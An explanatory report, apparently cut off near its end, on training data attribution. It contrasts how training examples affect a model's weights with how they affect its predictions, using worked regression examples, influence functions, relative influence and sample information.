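# Attributing weights to training examples, and how this differs from attributing predictions

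## Two questions about training data

Training data attribution, a field of machine learning research, traces a trained model back to the data it learned from. The model may be a language model trained on billions of words or a classifier trained on a few thousand labelled photographs. Developers use attribution to find mislabelled or deliberately poisoned data and to establish where an output came from. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) also describes a scheme for paying data contributors royalties for each query.

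Most research on training data attribution traces a model's outputs back to the training data. If a model labels a photograph as a dog, for example, a researcher looks for the training photographs that did most to produce that label. A smaller body of research looks for the data that most changed a particular weight or group of weights. The two searches use nearly the same mathematics but can identify different data, even in a model with only two weights.

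### Weights, loss and training steps

A neural network is a long formula that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each possible label. It does this by multiplying and adding numbers through many layers. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters, and training means adjusting them.

A training example is one item of data, usually an input paired with the output the developer wants. The loss is a number that grows as the model's output on an example gets further from the wanted one. The gradient of the loss has one entry for every weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. A training step moves the weights a short distance against the gradient to reduce the loss, and a setting called the learning rate controls how far they move.

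Suppose the model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ starts with both weights at 0 and is trained on one example with input (1, 1) and target output 2. The model predicts 0, so the squared-error loss is 4 and the gradient for each weight is 2 × (0 − 2) = −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step adds 0.4 to both weights, which raises the prediction to 0.8 and lowers the loss to 1.44. Real training repeats this many thousands of times, usually averaging the gradients of a batch of examples at each step. Each step depends on the weights produced by earlier steps, so a weight's final value does not show which examples produced it.

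Both kinds of attribution estimate the values in a table with one row for each training example. In prediction-level attribution, each column is a query, meaning an input whose output somebody wants to explain, and each cell holds one example's effect on the model's output or loss for that query. In weight-level attribution, each column is a weight, and each cell holds one example's effect on that weight's value. Researchers often merge the weight columns into larger units, such as all the weights of an attention head (a part of a language model that moves information between positions in a text).

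"Effect" can mean more than one thing. The simplest meaning is the removal effect, which is how the trained model would differ if the example had been left out. This report uses that meaning until the end of this section.

### A regression with four examples

Suppose the same two-weight model has four training examples:

- a: input (1, 1), wanted output 2
- b: input (1, 1), wanted output 4
- c: input (1, −1), wanted output 3
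- d: input (1, −1), wanted output 1

Least squares picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. Examples a and b have the same input, (1, 1), but different outputs, so the best prediction there is the average of their outputs, 3. At (1, −1), the best prediction is the average of the outputs of c and d, 2. The weights must therefore satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 3 and w₁ − w₂ = 2, which gives w₁ = 2.5 and w₂ = 0.5.

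If a is missing, b alone decides the prediction at (1, 1), which goes up to 4, and the weights become (3, 1). If c is missing instead, d alone decides the prediction at (1, −1), which goes down to 1, and the weights become (2, 1). The same reasoning for b and d completes both tables, set side by side here:

| Example left out | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ | Change in prediction at (1, 1) | Change in prediction at (1, −1) |
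|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| b | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| c | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| d | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |

Removing any one of the four examples changes each weight by 0.5, so the examples tie in the weight columns. But removing a changes the prediction at (1, 1) by 1, while removing c leaves it unchanged. This prediction is the sum of the two weights. Without a, both weights rise. Without c, one rises by 0.5 and the other falls by 0.5, so the changes cancel. Ranking examples by the size of their effect on the weights therefore can't distinguish a from c as an explanation of this prediction.

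The tie depends on how the model is written. The same model can be written with x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ as its features, as y = m₁(x₁ + x₂) + m₂(x₁ − x₂). Fitting this to the same data gives m₁ = 1.5 and m₂ = 1, so the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are still 2.5 and 0.5. But leaving out a now changes only m₁, from 1.5 to 2, and leaving out c changes only m₂, from 1 to 0.5. Every prediction is the same as before, with or without any of the examples. An analyst asking which examples determine the second weight would get all four in the original version and only c and d in the new one.

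Changing the units of measurement can alter the weight table. The University of Virginia Library's *Detecting Influential Points in Regression with DFBETA(S)* gives the example of a model that predicts people's weight from their height. In that model, one person's measured effect on the coefficient depends on whether height is in feet or metres. The weights of a neural network built from ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input, can be rescaled in a similar way without changing any of the network's outputs.

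The weight table still has meaning, because a developer who wants to edit or delete a particular weight has to work with the one stored in the file, whatever equivalent models might exist. But ranking examples by weight change, unlike ranking them by predictions, requires a reason to care about those particular weights.

### What regression diagnostics already separated

Statisticians had both tables in the 1970s. Computers had made it easy to fit regressions without looking at the data, and Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, wanted tools to show when a few data points determined the result. They changed an input to the regression, for instance by deleting one data point, and checked which outputs shifted. They listed fitted values and estimated parameters as separate outputs. One of their sketches shows a stray point near the middle of the horizontal axis that shifts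 the intercept of the fitted line but not its slope. An example can therefore affect only some columns of the weight table.

Two statistics from that line of work, which Belsley, Kuh and Welsch set out in a book of 1980, correspond closely to the two kinds of attribution. DFBETA is the change in a coefficient, the statistician's word for a weight in a regression:

DFBETAᵢⱼ = bⱼ − bⱼ₍ᵢ₎

Here bⱼ is coefficient j from a fit to all the data, and bⱼ₍ᵢ₎ is the same coefficient from a fit without example i. DFFITS is the change in a fitted value, which is the model's prediction for an input in the training data:

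DFFITSᵢ = (ŷᵢ − ŷᵢ₍ᵢ₎) / (s₍ᵢ₎ √hᵢ)

The numerator is the prediction at example i's input when the model is fitted with that example, minus the prediction there when it is fitted without it. In the denominator, s₍ᵢ₎ estimates the spread of the errors from the data without example i, and hᵢ is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly its position lets it pull the fit towards itself. Dividing by s₍ᵢ₎√hᵢ expresses the change in standard errors. DFBETAS scales DFBETA similarly, dividing it by the standard error of the coefficient.

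For example a in the four-point regression, DFBETA is −0.5 for each weight (the signs are opposite to those in the table above because the formula subtracts the new value from the old). The leverage is ½ and s₍ᵢ₎ is √2, so DFFITS is −1. DFFITS is also 1 or −1 for the other three examples. It doesn't show the prediction-level contrast between a and c because it measures each example's effect only at that example's own input. MathWorks' *Delete-1 Statistics*, part of the manual for its statistics software, gives DFBETAS as an n-by-p matrix and DFFITS as a column of n numbers, for n examples and p coefficients. A complete prediction table with every training input as a query would be n by n, and DFFITS covers only its diagonal.

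On real data, DFFITS and DFBETAS can rank the same examples differently. SAS Institute's *Influence Diagnostics* (1999) reports both for a curve fitted to 19 US population figures, whose terms are an intercept, the year and the year squared. DFFITS is −1.17 for the sixteenth figure and −0.39 for the first, so the sixteenth has about three times the effect on the prediction. But the first has more effect on the intercept, with a DFBETAS of −0.28 against −0.15 for the sixteenth, and more effect on the other two coefficients as well. The usual warning thresholds, adjusted for the size of the data set, are about 0.79 for DFFITS and 0.46 for DFBETAS here, so the sixteenth figure is well over the threshold for predictions but well under it for all three weights.

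Cook's distance, perhaps the best known of these diagnostics, is harder to place. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, set out to measure how far the whole vector of coefficients moves when one example goes:

Dᵢ = (b₍ᵢ₎ − b)ᵀ XᵀX (b₍ᵢ₎ − b) / (p s²)

In this formula, X is the matrix with one row for each example's input, p is the number of coefficients and s² is the estimated variance of the errors. Cook presented the distance as a measure of effects on weights, while the University of Virginia Library groups it with DFFITS as a measure of effects on predictions. Both descriptions are correct, because multiplying X by the change in the coefficients gives the changes in the fitted values, and the numerator is the sum of the squares of those changes. Leaving out example a changes the fitted values of a and b by 1 each, so the numerator is 2. The denominator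 is 2 × 2, so Cook's distance is 0.5.

Rewriting the model in sums and differences leaves that 0.5 unchanged but changes DFBETAS. Dividing by a standard error removes the dependence on units such as feet and metres, but example a still has a DFBETAS of about −0.71 for both weights in the original features, and −1 for one weight and 0 for the other in the rewritten ones. Cook's distance avoids this problem by combining the effects on all the weights into a single number per example, so it doesn't show the effect on each weight.

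An example's influence also differs from how badly the model fits it. In the American employment figures for 1947 to 1962 that Cook used as an illustration, 1956 had the largest residual after adjusting for its standard error, but removing 1951 or 1962 would move the coefficients more than removing any other year.

At the end of the same paper, Cook extended the measure to any combination of coefficients, which the analyst specifies with a vector z. If z holds the values of a new input, the measure gives the scaled change in the prediction for that input. If z is all zeros except for a single 1, it gives the change in one coefficient. In the four-point regression, for example, the prediction for the input (1, 0) is w₁. So for a linear model, each column of the weight table is also a column of the prediction table, for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

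### Koh and Liang's two formulas

Leaving out each example and refitting is easy with four examples. For n examples it takes n + 1 rounds of training, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out in their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), and for a large network even a few extra rounds may take too much computation. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang brought an older statistical shortcut, the influence function, to machine learning. It uses the finished model to estimate the effect of removing an example, without retraining.

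The derivation is short. Write θ for the list of all the weights and L(z) for the loss on a training example z. At the trained weights the average loss over the training data is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. Now give z a little extra emphasis by adding ε × L(z) to the average loss. The minimum moves. At the new minimum the gradient must again be zero, so the push from the extra term, ε∇L(z), has to balance against the slope that the average loss acquires as the weights leave their old position. For a small move that slope is H times the move, where H is the Hessian explained below. Solving for the move and dividing by ε gives the first formula:

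change in the weights = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Leaving z out altogether amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so the estimated removal effect on the weights is (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z). The second formula takes the product of this change with the gradient of the loss on a query:

change in the query's loss = −∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H is a square table with a row and a column for every weight. Each entry records how quickly the slope of the average loss with respect to one weight changes as another weight moves, and together the entries describe the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. In directions where the loss curves steeply, a small shift greatly raises the loss on the rest of the data, and multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the movement in that direction. Where the loss is nearly flat, the same gradient moves the weights a long way. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points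 to the removal of z. Entries off the diagonal allow a change in one weight to offset a change in another, so an example whose gradient involves only one weight can move several.

In the four-point regression, H is 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and the gradient of a's loss at the fitted weights is (2, 2). The estimated effect of leaving a out is ¼ × ½ × (2, 2) = (0.25, 0.25). For c it is (−0.25, +0.25). The estimated effect on the prediction at (1, 1) is the dot product of each of these with that prediction's gradient, (1, 1), which gives 0.5 for a and 0 for c. The estimates are correct that leaving out either point changes the weights but only leaving out a changes this prediction. However, every non-zero estimate is half the true value.

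Cook had already given the missing factor for linear regression. The exact change is the estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the leverage, so with a leverage of ½ the exact change is twice the estimate. The average leverage is the number of weights divided by the number of examples. With two weights and a thousand examples, it is 0.002, and the error almost disappears.

Neural networks introduce other errors, because the derivation assumes that the loss has a single, bowl-shaped minimum and that training reached it exactly. Neither assumption holds for a typical network. Koh and Liang checked the second formula by removing examples and retraining. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They also tested a small convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, and argued that the estimates stay useful when the assumptions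 fail. But a later paper, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), states that such approximations have often agreed poorly with retraining in neural networks, which is why some researchers now prefer methods that differentiate through the entire training run.

Accounts of influence functions tend to treat the first formula as a step towards the second. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) defines influence as the effect on the parameters "and, consequently, predictions", and the University of Cambridge's lecture course *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the change in the weights only to derive the effect on the loss at a test point. In practice, the computation often skips this step. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a million million entries, so Koh and Liang never write it out. For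 each query, they approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the query's gradient, using only products of H with vectors, and then compare the result with each example's gradient. This fills in a column of the prediction table without computing how any single example moved the weights.

### One calculation, many possible measurements

A more general definition shows how the tables are related. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes machine learning as three steps: choose the training data, run a learning algorithm on them, and measure the resulting model. It represents the choice of data by a list of multipliers, one for each example's loss, where 1 keeps the example as it is and 0 removes it. Together, the three steps form a function from a list of multipliers to a measured number. Evaluating this function directly requires training a model. A predictive data attribution is a second, explicit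 function that approximates the first and is quick to compute. It succeeds if its output for a changed data set is close to the measurement after retraining on that data set.

The measurement can be the loss on one test input, as in most of the literature, or the total loss on a whole test set. *Concept Influence* (2026) requires only that the behaviour of interest be a differentiable function from the weights to a number. The value of weight 700 is such a function, and its gradient is 1 for weight 700 and 0 for all the others. Replacing the query's gradient in the second formula with this gradient gives the entry for weight 700 in the first. The two kinds of attribution therefore share the same mathematics and differ in what is measured.

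Chen and colleagues write this as the matrix equation Y = VᵀJ. J is the transpose of the weight table, with a row for each weight and a column for each training example. V holds the gradient of each query's measurement with respect to the weights. The product Y is the prediction table, with a row for each query. The cells of J and Y are rates of change as an example's multiplier moves away from 1, so they only approximate the effects of removal. In a linear regression, the product rule also holds exactly for full removals, as the four-point table shows. In a network, a large change in the weights can change the outputs nonlinearly, which the gradient at the starting point does not capture.

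The equation also shows that computing Y from J is easier than recovering J from Y. Anyone who has J can compute the row of Y for a new query with one multiplication. The royalty scheme in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* relies on this. It works out in advance how each source of data affects the parameters, then prices each query with little computation when it arrives. Recovering J from Y takes as many independent queries as there are weights. In the four-point regression, the effect of an example on the prediction at (1, 1) determines the sum of the two weight changes but not their difference. J is hard to store because it is so large. The language model in the experiments of Chen and colleagues has 92 million weights, which is small by current standards, yet a full J for it would hold 92 million numbers for every training example.

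The phrase "had the example been left out" is also ambiguous because training usually involves chance, in the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data give different models. Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish an example's effect on the average outcome of training from its effect on one specific model, and they isolate the second by holding every source of chance fixed. The average is often informative enough for predictions, but its meaning is less clear for weights, since two runs from different starting values can make similar predictions even when the same weight has quite different values in each.

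### What an example would change, and what it did

A removal effect describes how training would have gone without an example. A second question is what the example contributed to the actual training run. Each training step changes the weights by an amount that splits into one share for each example in the batch. An example's running account is the sum of its shares over the whole run.

The answers to the two questions can disagree completely. For example, the model y = wx starts with its one weight at 0 and trains on two copies of the same example, x = 1 with target output 5. Each copy's gradient at the start is 2 × (0 − 5) = −10. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the two gradients averaged, the weight moves to 1, then 1.8, then 2.44, and eventually settles at 5. Each copy supplies half of every step, so its total contribution is 2.5. If one copy is removed and training starts again from 0,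 the average gradient is still −10, and the weight takes the same steps to 5. Removing either copy alone therefore changes nothing, but removing both leaves the weight at 0.

Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Someone who must make a model behave as if it had never seen a document needs the removal effect, which may be almost zero if the document has a duplicate elsewhere in the data. Someone studying how a weight reached its value needs the running account. Under plain gradient descent, the running accounts of all the examples add up exactly to the weight's net change. Removal effects lack this property. Those of the two copies add up to zero, although the weight changed by 5.

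Published methods divide roughly along this line. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) puts influence functions, which approximate retraining without an example, in one family, and methods that follow the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) or path of a training run in another. It also lists Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory and average what an example adds to different subsets of the data. With the two copies, whichever joins first adds 5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 2.5. This matches the running account here because the copies are interchangeable, but there is no reason to expect a match in general.

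Running accounts have their own problem when examples contradict each other, because the accounts can keep changing after the weights have stopped. Suppose gradient descent has fitted the four-point regression at (2.5, 0.5), and training continues with a learning rate of 0.1, averaging all four gradients at each step. The weights don't change, because the gradients cancel. But a still pushes the prediction at (1, 1) down and b pushes it up, so every step adds −0.05 to a's account for each weight and +0.05 to b's. After a hundred more steps, a's account has fallen by 5 for each weight and b's has risen by 5, though the model hasn't changed. The removal effect of a is still half a unit on each weight.

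## Ranking the same examples both ways

In the four-point regression, examples a and c change the weights by the same amount but change a prediction by different amounts. Two studies made similar comparisons on real data. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) divided each example's effect on one query by its effect on the whole model, which changed the list of top examples almost completely. *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information* (Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues, 2021) measured how much each example changes the weights and how much it changes the outputs, and showed which matrix connects the two measures.

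### Why outliers top so many lists

Koh and Liang's second formula is the dot product of the gradient of the query's loss and the estimated change in the weights when a training example gains emphasis. A dot product equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The query's gradient is the same for every training example, so an example's rank depends on how far it moves the weights and how closely that movement lines up with the query's gradient.

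Outliers and mislabelled examples tend to move the weights far. The rest of the data train the model towards a different answer, so these examples keep a high loss, which usually comes with a large gradient. If a query's gradient has length 1, a mislabelled example that moves the weights 10 units at 60 degrees to that gradient scores 10 × 0.5 = 5, while a typical example that moves them 2 units in the gradient's direction scores 2. The mislabelled example would also score above 2 for any other query whose gradient has length 1 and lies within about 78 degrees of the direction in which the example moves the weights. It can therefore rank first for many queries that have little in common.

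Barshan and colleagues found this pattern in a small network that classifies surnames by language, trained on 20,000 surnames from 18 languages. The network correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The training names with the most influence on that prediction included Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, which are Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese. Because the network misclassifies these names, training on them shifts its predictions strongly towards "Russian" for Vasyukov and every other Russian name.

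These examples do affect the prediction, so the ranking isn't a mistake. Barshan and colleagues accept that a developer looking for bad data would want to see them. But they object that a user who asks why the network called Vasyukov Russian learns little from a list of the network's errors, especially if the same list appears for other names.

### Dividing by the effect on the model

RelatIF, short for relative influence, selects the training example whose reweighting would change the query's loss most within a limit on how much the model may change. Barshan and colleagues give two versions, one limiting the change in the weights and one limiting the change in the losses.

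In the first version, the weights may move by a distance of at most δ. Write gᵢ for the gradient of example i's loss and ε for the extra emphasis on that example. By Koh and Liang's first formula, the weights move by |ε| × ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖, where the double bars mean the length of a vector. The largest permitted emphasis is therefore δ / ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖. The query's loss changes in proportion to ε, so its largest permitted change is δ times the example's ordinary influence divided by ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖. Since δ is the same for every example, it drops out of the ranking:

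θ-relative influence = influence on the query / ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖

This is a prediction-level score divided by a weight-level one. In the case above, the mislabelled example now scores 5/10 = 0.5 and the typical one scores 2/2 = 1, so the order reverses. The division removes the length of the movement, so only the cosine of the angle affects the ranking.

The second version applies to models that output probabilities, with the negative log of the probability as the loss. It limits the expected squared change in loss, averaged over the labels that the model itself would give to the training inputs. Let F be the average of ggᵀ over those inputs and labels, where g is the gradient of the loss on each. F is called the Fisher information matrix, and here it takes the place of the Hessian H. Reweighting example i changes the loss at another point by −gᵀF⁻¹gᵢε. Squaring this and averaging gives ε²gᵢᵀF⁻¹FF⁻¹gᵢ,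 which simplifies to ε²gᵢᵀF⁻¹gᵢ. The score is then:

ℓ-relative influence = influence on the query / √(gᵢᵀF⁻¹gᵢ)

The quantity under the square root is the example's influence on its own loss. Rescaling the weights doesn't change it, but ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖ depends on the units of each weight, as the weight table for the regression does.

Both versions take more computation than ordinary influence, because they need a product with H⁻¹ for every training example as well as every query. For larger models, Barshan and colleagues therefore approximated H with separate blocks and computed all the denominators in advance.

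### How the lists changed

They compared the scores on a logistic regression trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and a convolutional network with 24,234 weights trained on CIFAR10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). For each of 10,000 test images, they found the training image with the largest helpful influence. The table gives the number of different training images that ranked first at least once, and the mean probability the model gave to those images' labels.

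| Data | Score | Different images in first place | Mean probability of their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary influence | 2,704 | 0.168 |
| MNIST | θ-relative | 8,582 | 0.929 |
| MNIST | ℓ-relative | 8,776 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR10 | Ordinary influence | 2,279 | 0.431 |
| CIFAR10 | θ-relative | 8,264 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR10 | ℓ-relative | 8,336 | 0.931 |

Ordinary influence often returned the same images for different queries, mostly ones that the model fitted badly. Either version of relative influence returned a different image for most queries, usually one that the model fitted well. The network misclassified one photograph of a red truck as a car, and the top training images for that prediction included several red cars. For the name Vasyukov, the list became Gasyukov, Tsayukov, Tzarakov and other Russian names ending in "kov".

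A list of top-ranked examples can look sensible without containing the ones that affected the prediction. To check this, Barshan and colleagues removed the top training example under each score for each of 100 test digits, and retrained the logistic regression with the same random seed. Removing the top example by ordinary influence changed the query's loss by 0.0106 on average and moved the weights by 0.039. For θ-relative influence the figures were 0.0084 and 0.004, about four-fifths of the effect on the query and a tenth of the effect on the weights. The difference in query loss is smaller than the standard error of either figure, so it may be chance. The combined change in loss over the whole training set was 0.879 for ordinary influence and 0.080 for θ-relative influence.

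Removing the training image nearest to the query by pixel distance changed the query's loss by only 0.0048, so relative influence did more than pick out similar-looking images. But its advantage over ordinary influence is less clear when each query's change in loss is divided by the change in the weights before averaging. The mean ratio was 0.459 (standard error 0.226) for θ-relative influence and 0.311 (standard error 0.167) for ordinary influence.

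### A test with planted rules

*Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (2024) objects that the constraint in RelatIF lacks theoretical support and that the evaluation doesn't directly show that the chosen examples are the most influential. The first objection has merit. The formula follows from the constraint, but the mathematics doesn't establish that a good explanation must leave the rest of the model unchanged. As for the second objection, the retraining results for the digits show that the chosen examples do affect the query, but at best as much as those chosen by ordinary influence.

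Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, ran a harder test by planting rules in a set of text messages labelled as spam or not spam. Under one rule, every message in French counted as spam. They first checked that the classifier had learned each rule. Then, for queries to which a rule applied, they measured the share of returned training messages that met the rule's condition, regardless of their labels. With two messages per explanation, the share was 0.76 for ordinary influence and 0.2 for relative influence. With ten, it was 0.82 and 0.3.

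The messages that followed or broke a rule often had high losses because their labels were ambiguous, so dividing by their overall effect pushed them down the list, even though these messages had taught the classifier the rule. On photographs of dogs and fish, the same authors found that relative influence returned images more similar to the query. With two images per explanation, the average similarity was 0.74, against 0.5. An example can therefore look more relevant to a query but be less useful for explaining the model's behavior.

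Later studies have adopted the division for larger models. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) again found that ordinary influence tended to return outliers and high-loss images. It switched to the cosine between the two gradients, which leaves out the curvature, and got images that looked like the query. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) normalized the scores of a language model's training sentences to keep those with large gradients from dominating. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did the same for GPT-2-type language models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained models with and without the sentences containing a grammatical pattern or a fact, and found that high-scoring sentences were on average relevant to that pattern or fact, though they didn't always contain it. Because the scores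 were already normalized, this result doesn't show how much the normalization contributed.

### Information in the weights

Relative influence uses the size of the weight change only as a divisor. Harutyunyan and colleagues, starting from information theory, used it as the score itself. Repeated training runs on the same data give a distribution of weights, and leaving out an example can change that distribution. They define the example's sample information as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution with the example to the distribution without it. This is the average, over weights drawn from the first distribution, of the log of the ratio of their probability under the first to their probability under the second. It is zero if the distributions are identical.

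They originally wanted to compare training on the example with training on a random replacement for it, averaged over all possible replacements, but this takes far too many training runs. Comparing with training without the example instead gives an upper bound that holds on average over possible examples, as Harutyunyan makes explicit in his doctoral thesis, *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (2023). The bound can be loose. In a toy regression with 80 points, the original quantity was about 1.3 for one point and the bound was about 3.0.

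The definition fails for deterministic training. With a fixed random seed, training gives a single set of weights w with example i and a single set w₋ᵢ without it. Each distribution shrinks to a point, and unless the two points coincide, the second distribution gives w zero probability and the divergence is infinite, so an example that moved one weight by a billionth would score the same as one that moved every weight by 10.

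To avoid this, Harutyunyan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to both sets of weights, with mean zero and covariance Σ (a table giving the size of the noise in each weight and how the noise in different weights is related). The noise exists only for the purpose of measurement, and the network keeps its trained weights. The divergence now has a simple formula. Write Δ for w − w₋ᵢ and ξ for a draw of the noise. A draw from the first cloud, w + ξ, lies ξ away from the first centre and Δ + ξ away from the second. The log probability under a Gaussian is a constant minus ½dᵀΣ⁻¹d, where d is the displacement from the centre. The constant is the same for both clouds, so the log of the ratio is

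½(Δ + ξ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(Δ + ξ) − ½ξᵀΣ⁻¹ξ = ½ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ + ΔᵀΣ⁻¹ξ

The noise averages to zero, so the last term disappears:

sample information in the weights = ½ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ

If every weight gets independent noise of variance σ², this is the squared length of the weight change divided by 2σ². If the noise varies by direction, a change counts for less in directions where the noise is larger.

### From weights to outputs

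The functional version adds noise of variance σ² to the network's outputs instead. The same derivation gives the squared change in output, averaged over query inputs and divided by 2σ². When the weight change is small, the change in output at input x is approximately ∇f(x)ᵀΔ, where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Squaring and averaging this gives

functional sample information ≈ ΔᵀFΔ / (2σ²), with F the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

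This F is the Fisher information matrix again, for a model whose outputs have Gaussian noise of variance 1. It gives more importance to directions of weight change that affect the outputs more. Setting Σ to F⁻¹ in the weight formula gives the functional formula with σ = 1.

In the four-point regression, suppose that the only query is (1, 1). The gradient of the prediction is then (1, 1), and all four entries of F are 1. Removing a moves the two weights by 0.5 in the same direction, and removing c moves them by 0.5 in opposite directions. The squared weight change is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 in both cases. But ΔᵀFΔ is the square of the sum of the two changes, which is 1 for a and 0 for c. So the weight measure with equal noise ties the two examples, while the functional measure gives c nothing. (This F has no inverse. The matching Σ would need infinite noise in the direction where one weight rises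 as much as the other falls.)

Only the choice of queries breaks the tie. If half the queries are (1, 1) and half are (1, −1), F has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and both measures give 0.5 for every example.

F also connects the two versions of relative influence. In the second version, the weight change per unit of emphasis is F⁻¹gᵢ, up to sign. Substituting this for Δ in ΔᵀFΔ gives gᵢᵀF⁻¹gᵢ, the quantity under the square root in the ℓ-relative score. The first version therefore divides by the square root of ΔᵀΔ and the second by the square root of ΔᵀFΔ, where the average in F is over the training inputs.

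Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest another choice for Σ, the spread of the weights as stochastic gradient descent, which trains on random batches, keeps moving them around the minimum. If the gradient noise is the same in every direction, the measure becomes proportional to ΔᵀHΔ. For linear regression, this is Cook's measure again, so with this noise a score for information in the weights is also a score for predictions on the training inputs.

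### Agreement with retraining

To avoid retraining for every example, Harutyunyan and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around its starting weights w₀:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)ᵀ(w − w₀)

The approximation is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of the input. With squared-error loss, the result of gradient descent has an exact formula, so we can directly calculate the effect of removing an example, even if training stops before it converges.

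They checked the estimates by retraining without each example, using 1,000 training images per task. The tasks were telling 4s from 9s in MNIST and telling cats from dogs. The table shows the correlation between estimated and actual squared changes, for the linear approximation and for influence functions. None of these runs used weight decay, a penalty that here keeps the weights close to their starting values.

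| Network | Weights, linear | Weights, influence | Predictions, linear | Predictions, influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one wide hidden layer | 0.987 | 0.935 | 0.993 | 0.920 |
| Digits, convolutional, from scratch | 0.193 | 0.319 | 0.033 | 0.647 |
| Digits, convolutional, pretrained | 0.870 | 0.736 | 0.875 | 0.770 |
| Cats and dogs, ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.895 | 0.675 | 0.877 | 0.530 |
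| Cats and dogs, ResNet-50, pretrained | 0.968 | 0.897 | 0.895 | 0.715 |

The linear approximation works well for very wide networks and for pretrained ones, whose weights don't have to change much from their starting values. But it fails for the small convolutional network trained from scratch, where its correlation with the actual prediction changes is almost zero. The approximation was about 30 times faster than influence functions.

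A good estimate of one kind of change doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the other. For ResNet-50 with weight decay, influence functions had a correlation of 0.912 with the actual weight changes but only 0.506 with the prediction changes. For the convolutional network trained from scratch without weight decay, the correlation was higher for predictions (0.647) than for weights (0.319). One possible reason is that the weight correlation compares only the lengths of the changes. An estimate with the right length but the wrong direction would do well on weights and badly on predictions. Errors in directions that hardly affect the outputs would lower the weight correlation but have little effect on the prediction correlation.

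### Which examples scored high

These correlations compare each estimate with its own target, so they don't show how often the weight ranking and the prediction ranking of the same examples disagree. Harutyunyan and colleagues say the two measures behave in qualitatively different ways, but their lists of high-scoring examples use the functional measure, which takes less computation because it needs only the outputs. Their evidence that the rankings differ is therefore algebraic, and how much they differ in a real network remains an open question.

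On the functional measure, most examples scored low, and those that scored high were hard or unusual. When the researchers gave wrong labels to 10 per cent of the images in three classification tasks, the mislabelled images scored higher on average. In a data set of pets and deer, where the pets were 4,000 dogs and 200 cats, the cats scored higher than the dogs. When a network trained on 500 house numbers photographed in the street and 500 of the plainer MNIST digits, the house numbers scored higher.

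So outliers tend to rank high on outputs as well as on weights when the outputs are averaged over many queries. Retraining the digit classifier in *RelatIF* supports this. The outliers picked by ordinary influence moved the weights about ten times as far as the other examples did and changed the training losses about eleven times as much. The two rankings can differ more when the query is a single input, as with (1, 1) in the regression, because most directions in weight space then have no effect on the output.

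Both measures count only what an example adds to the rest of the data, so an example with a low score can still be useful. Removing the lowest-scoring digits did little harm to test accuracy at first. The results improved when the researchers removed 5 per cent at a time and recalculated the scores, because an example becomes more informative once similar ones are gone. But when more than 80 per cent of the digits were removed, removing the lowest-scoring ones harmed accuracy more than removing the highest-scoring ones, because the few examples left were mostly hard or unusual.

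The scores also depend on the network. For cats and dogs, functional scores from ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which has a different design, had a correlation of about 0.45. Scores from versions of ResNet-18 that differed only in the random starting values of the final layer had a correlation of about 0.36.

The retraining figures for relative influence come from logistic regression, and those for sample information come from image classifiers with 1,000 training examples, so neither study retrained a language model. In the linear approximation, F stays fixed throughout training. But in a language model trained from scratch, how sensitive the outputs are to each weight can change a great deal during training, so an early change in a weight may affect the final predictions more or less than the same change made later.

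## Recording every weight change in a small language model

Barshan, Harutyunyan and their colleagues estimated how far each example moves the weights. If the model is small, a researcher can instead save every weight change during training. Robert Krzyzanowski did this in *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He wanted to see how the working parts of a language model form, partly because some defects may be easier to find during training than afterwards.

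### What the record contains

Krzyzanowski trained models with 12.2 million weights to predict the next word in WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each model had three layers, each with four attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons that processes each position in the text separately. The training examples were 35-word passages, and each model trained on all of them five times, in batches of 20.

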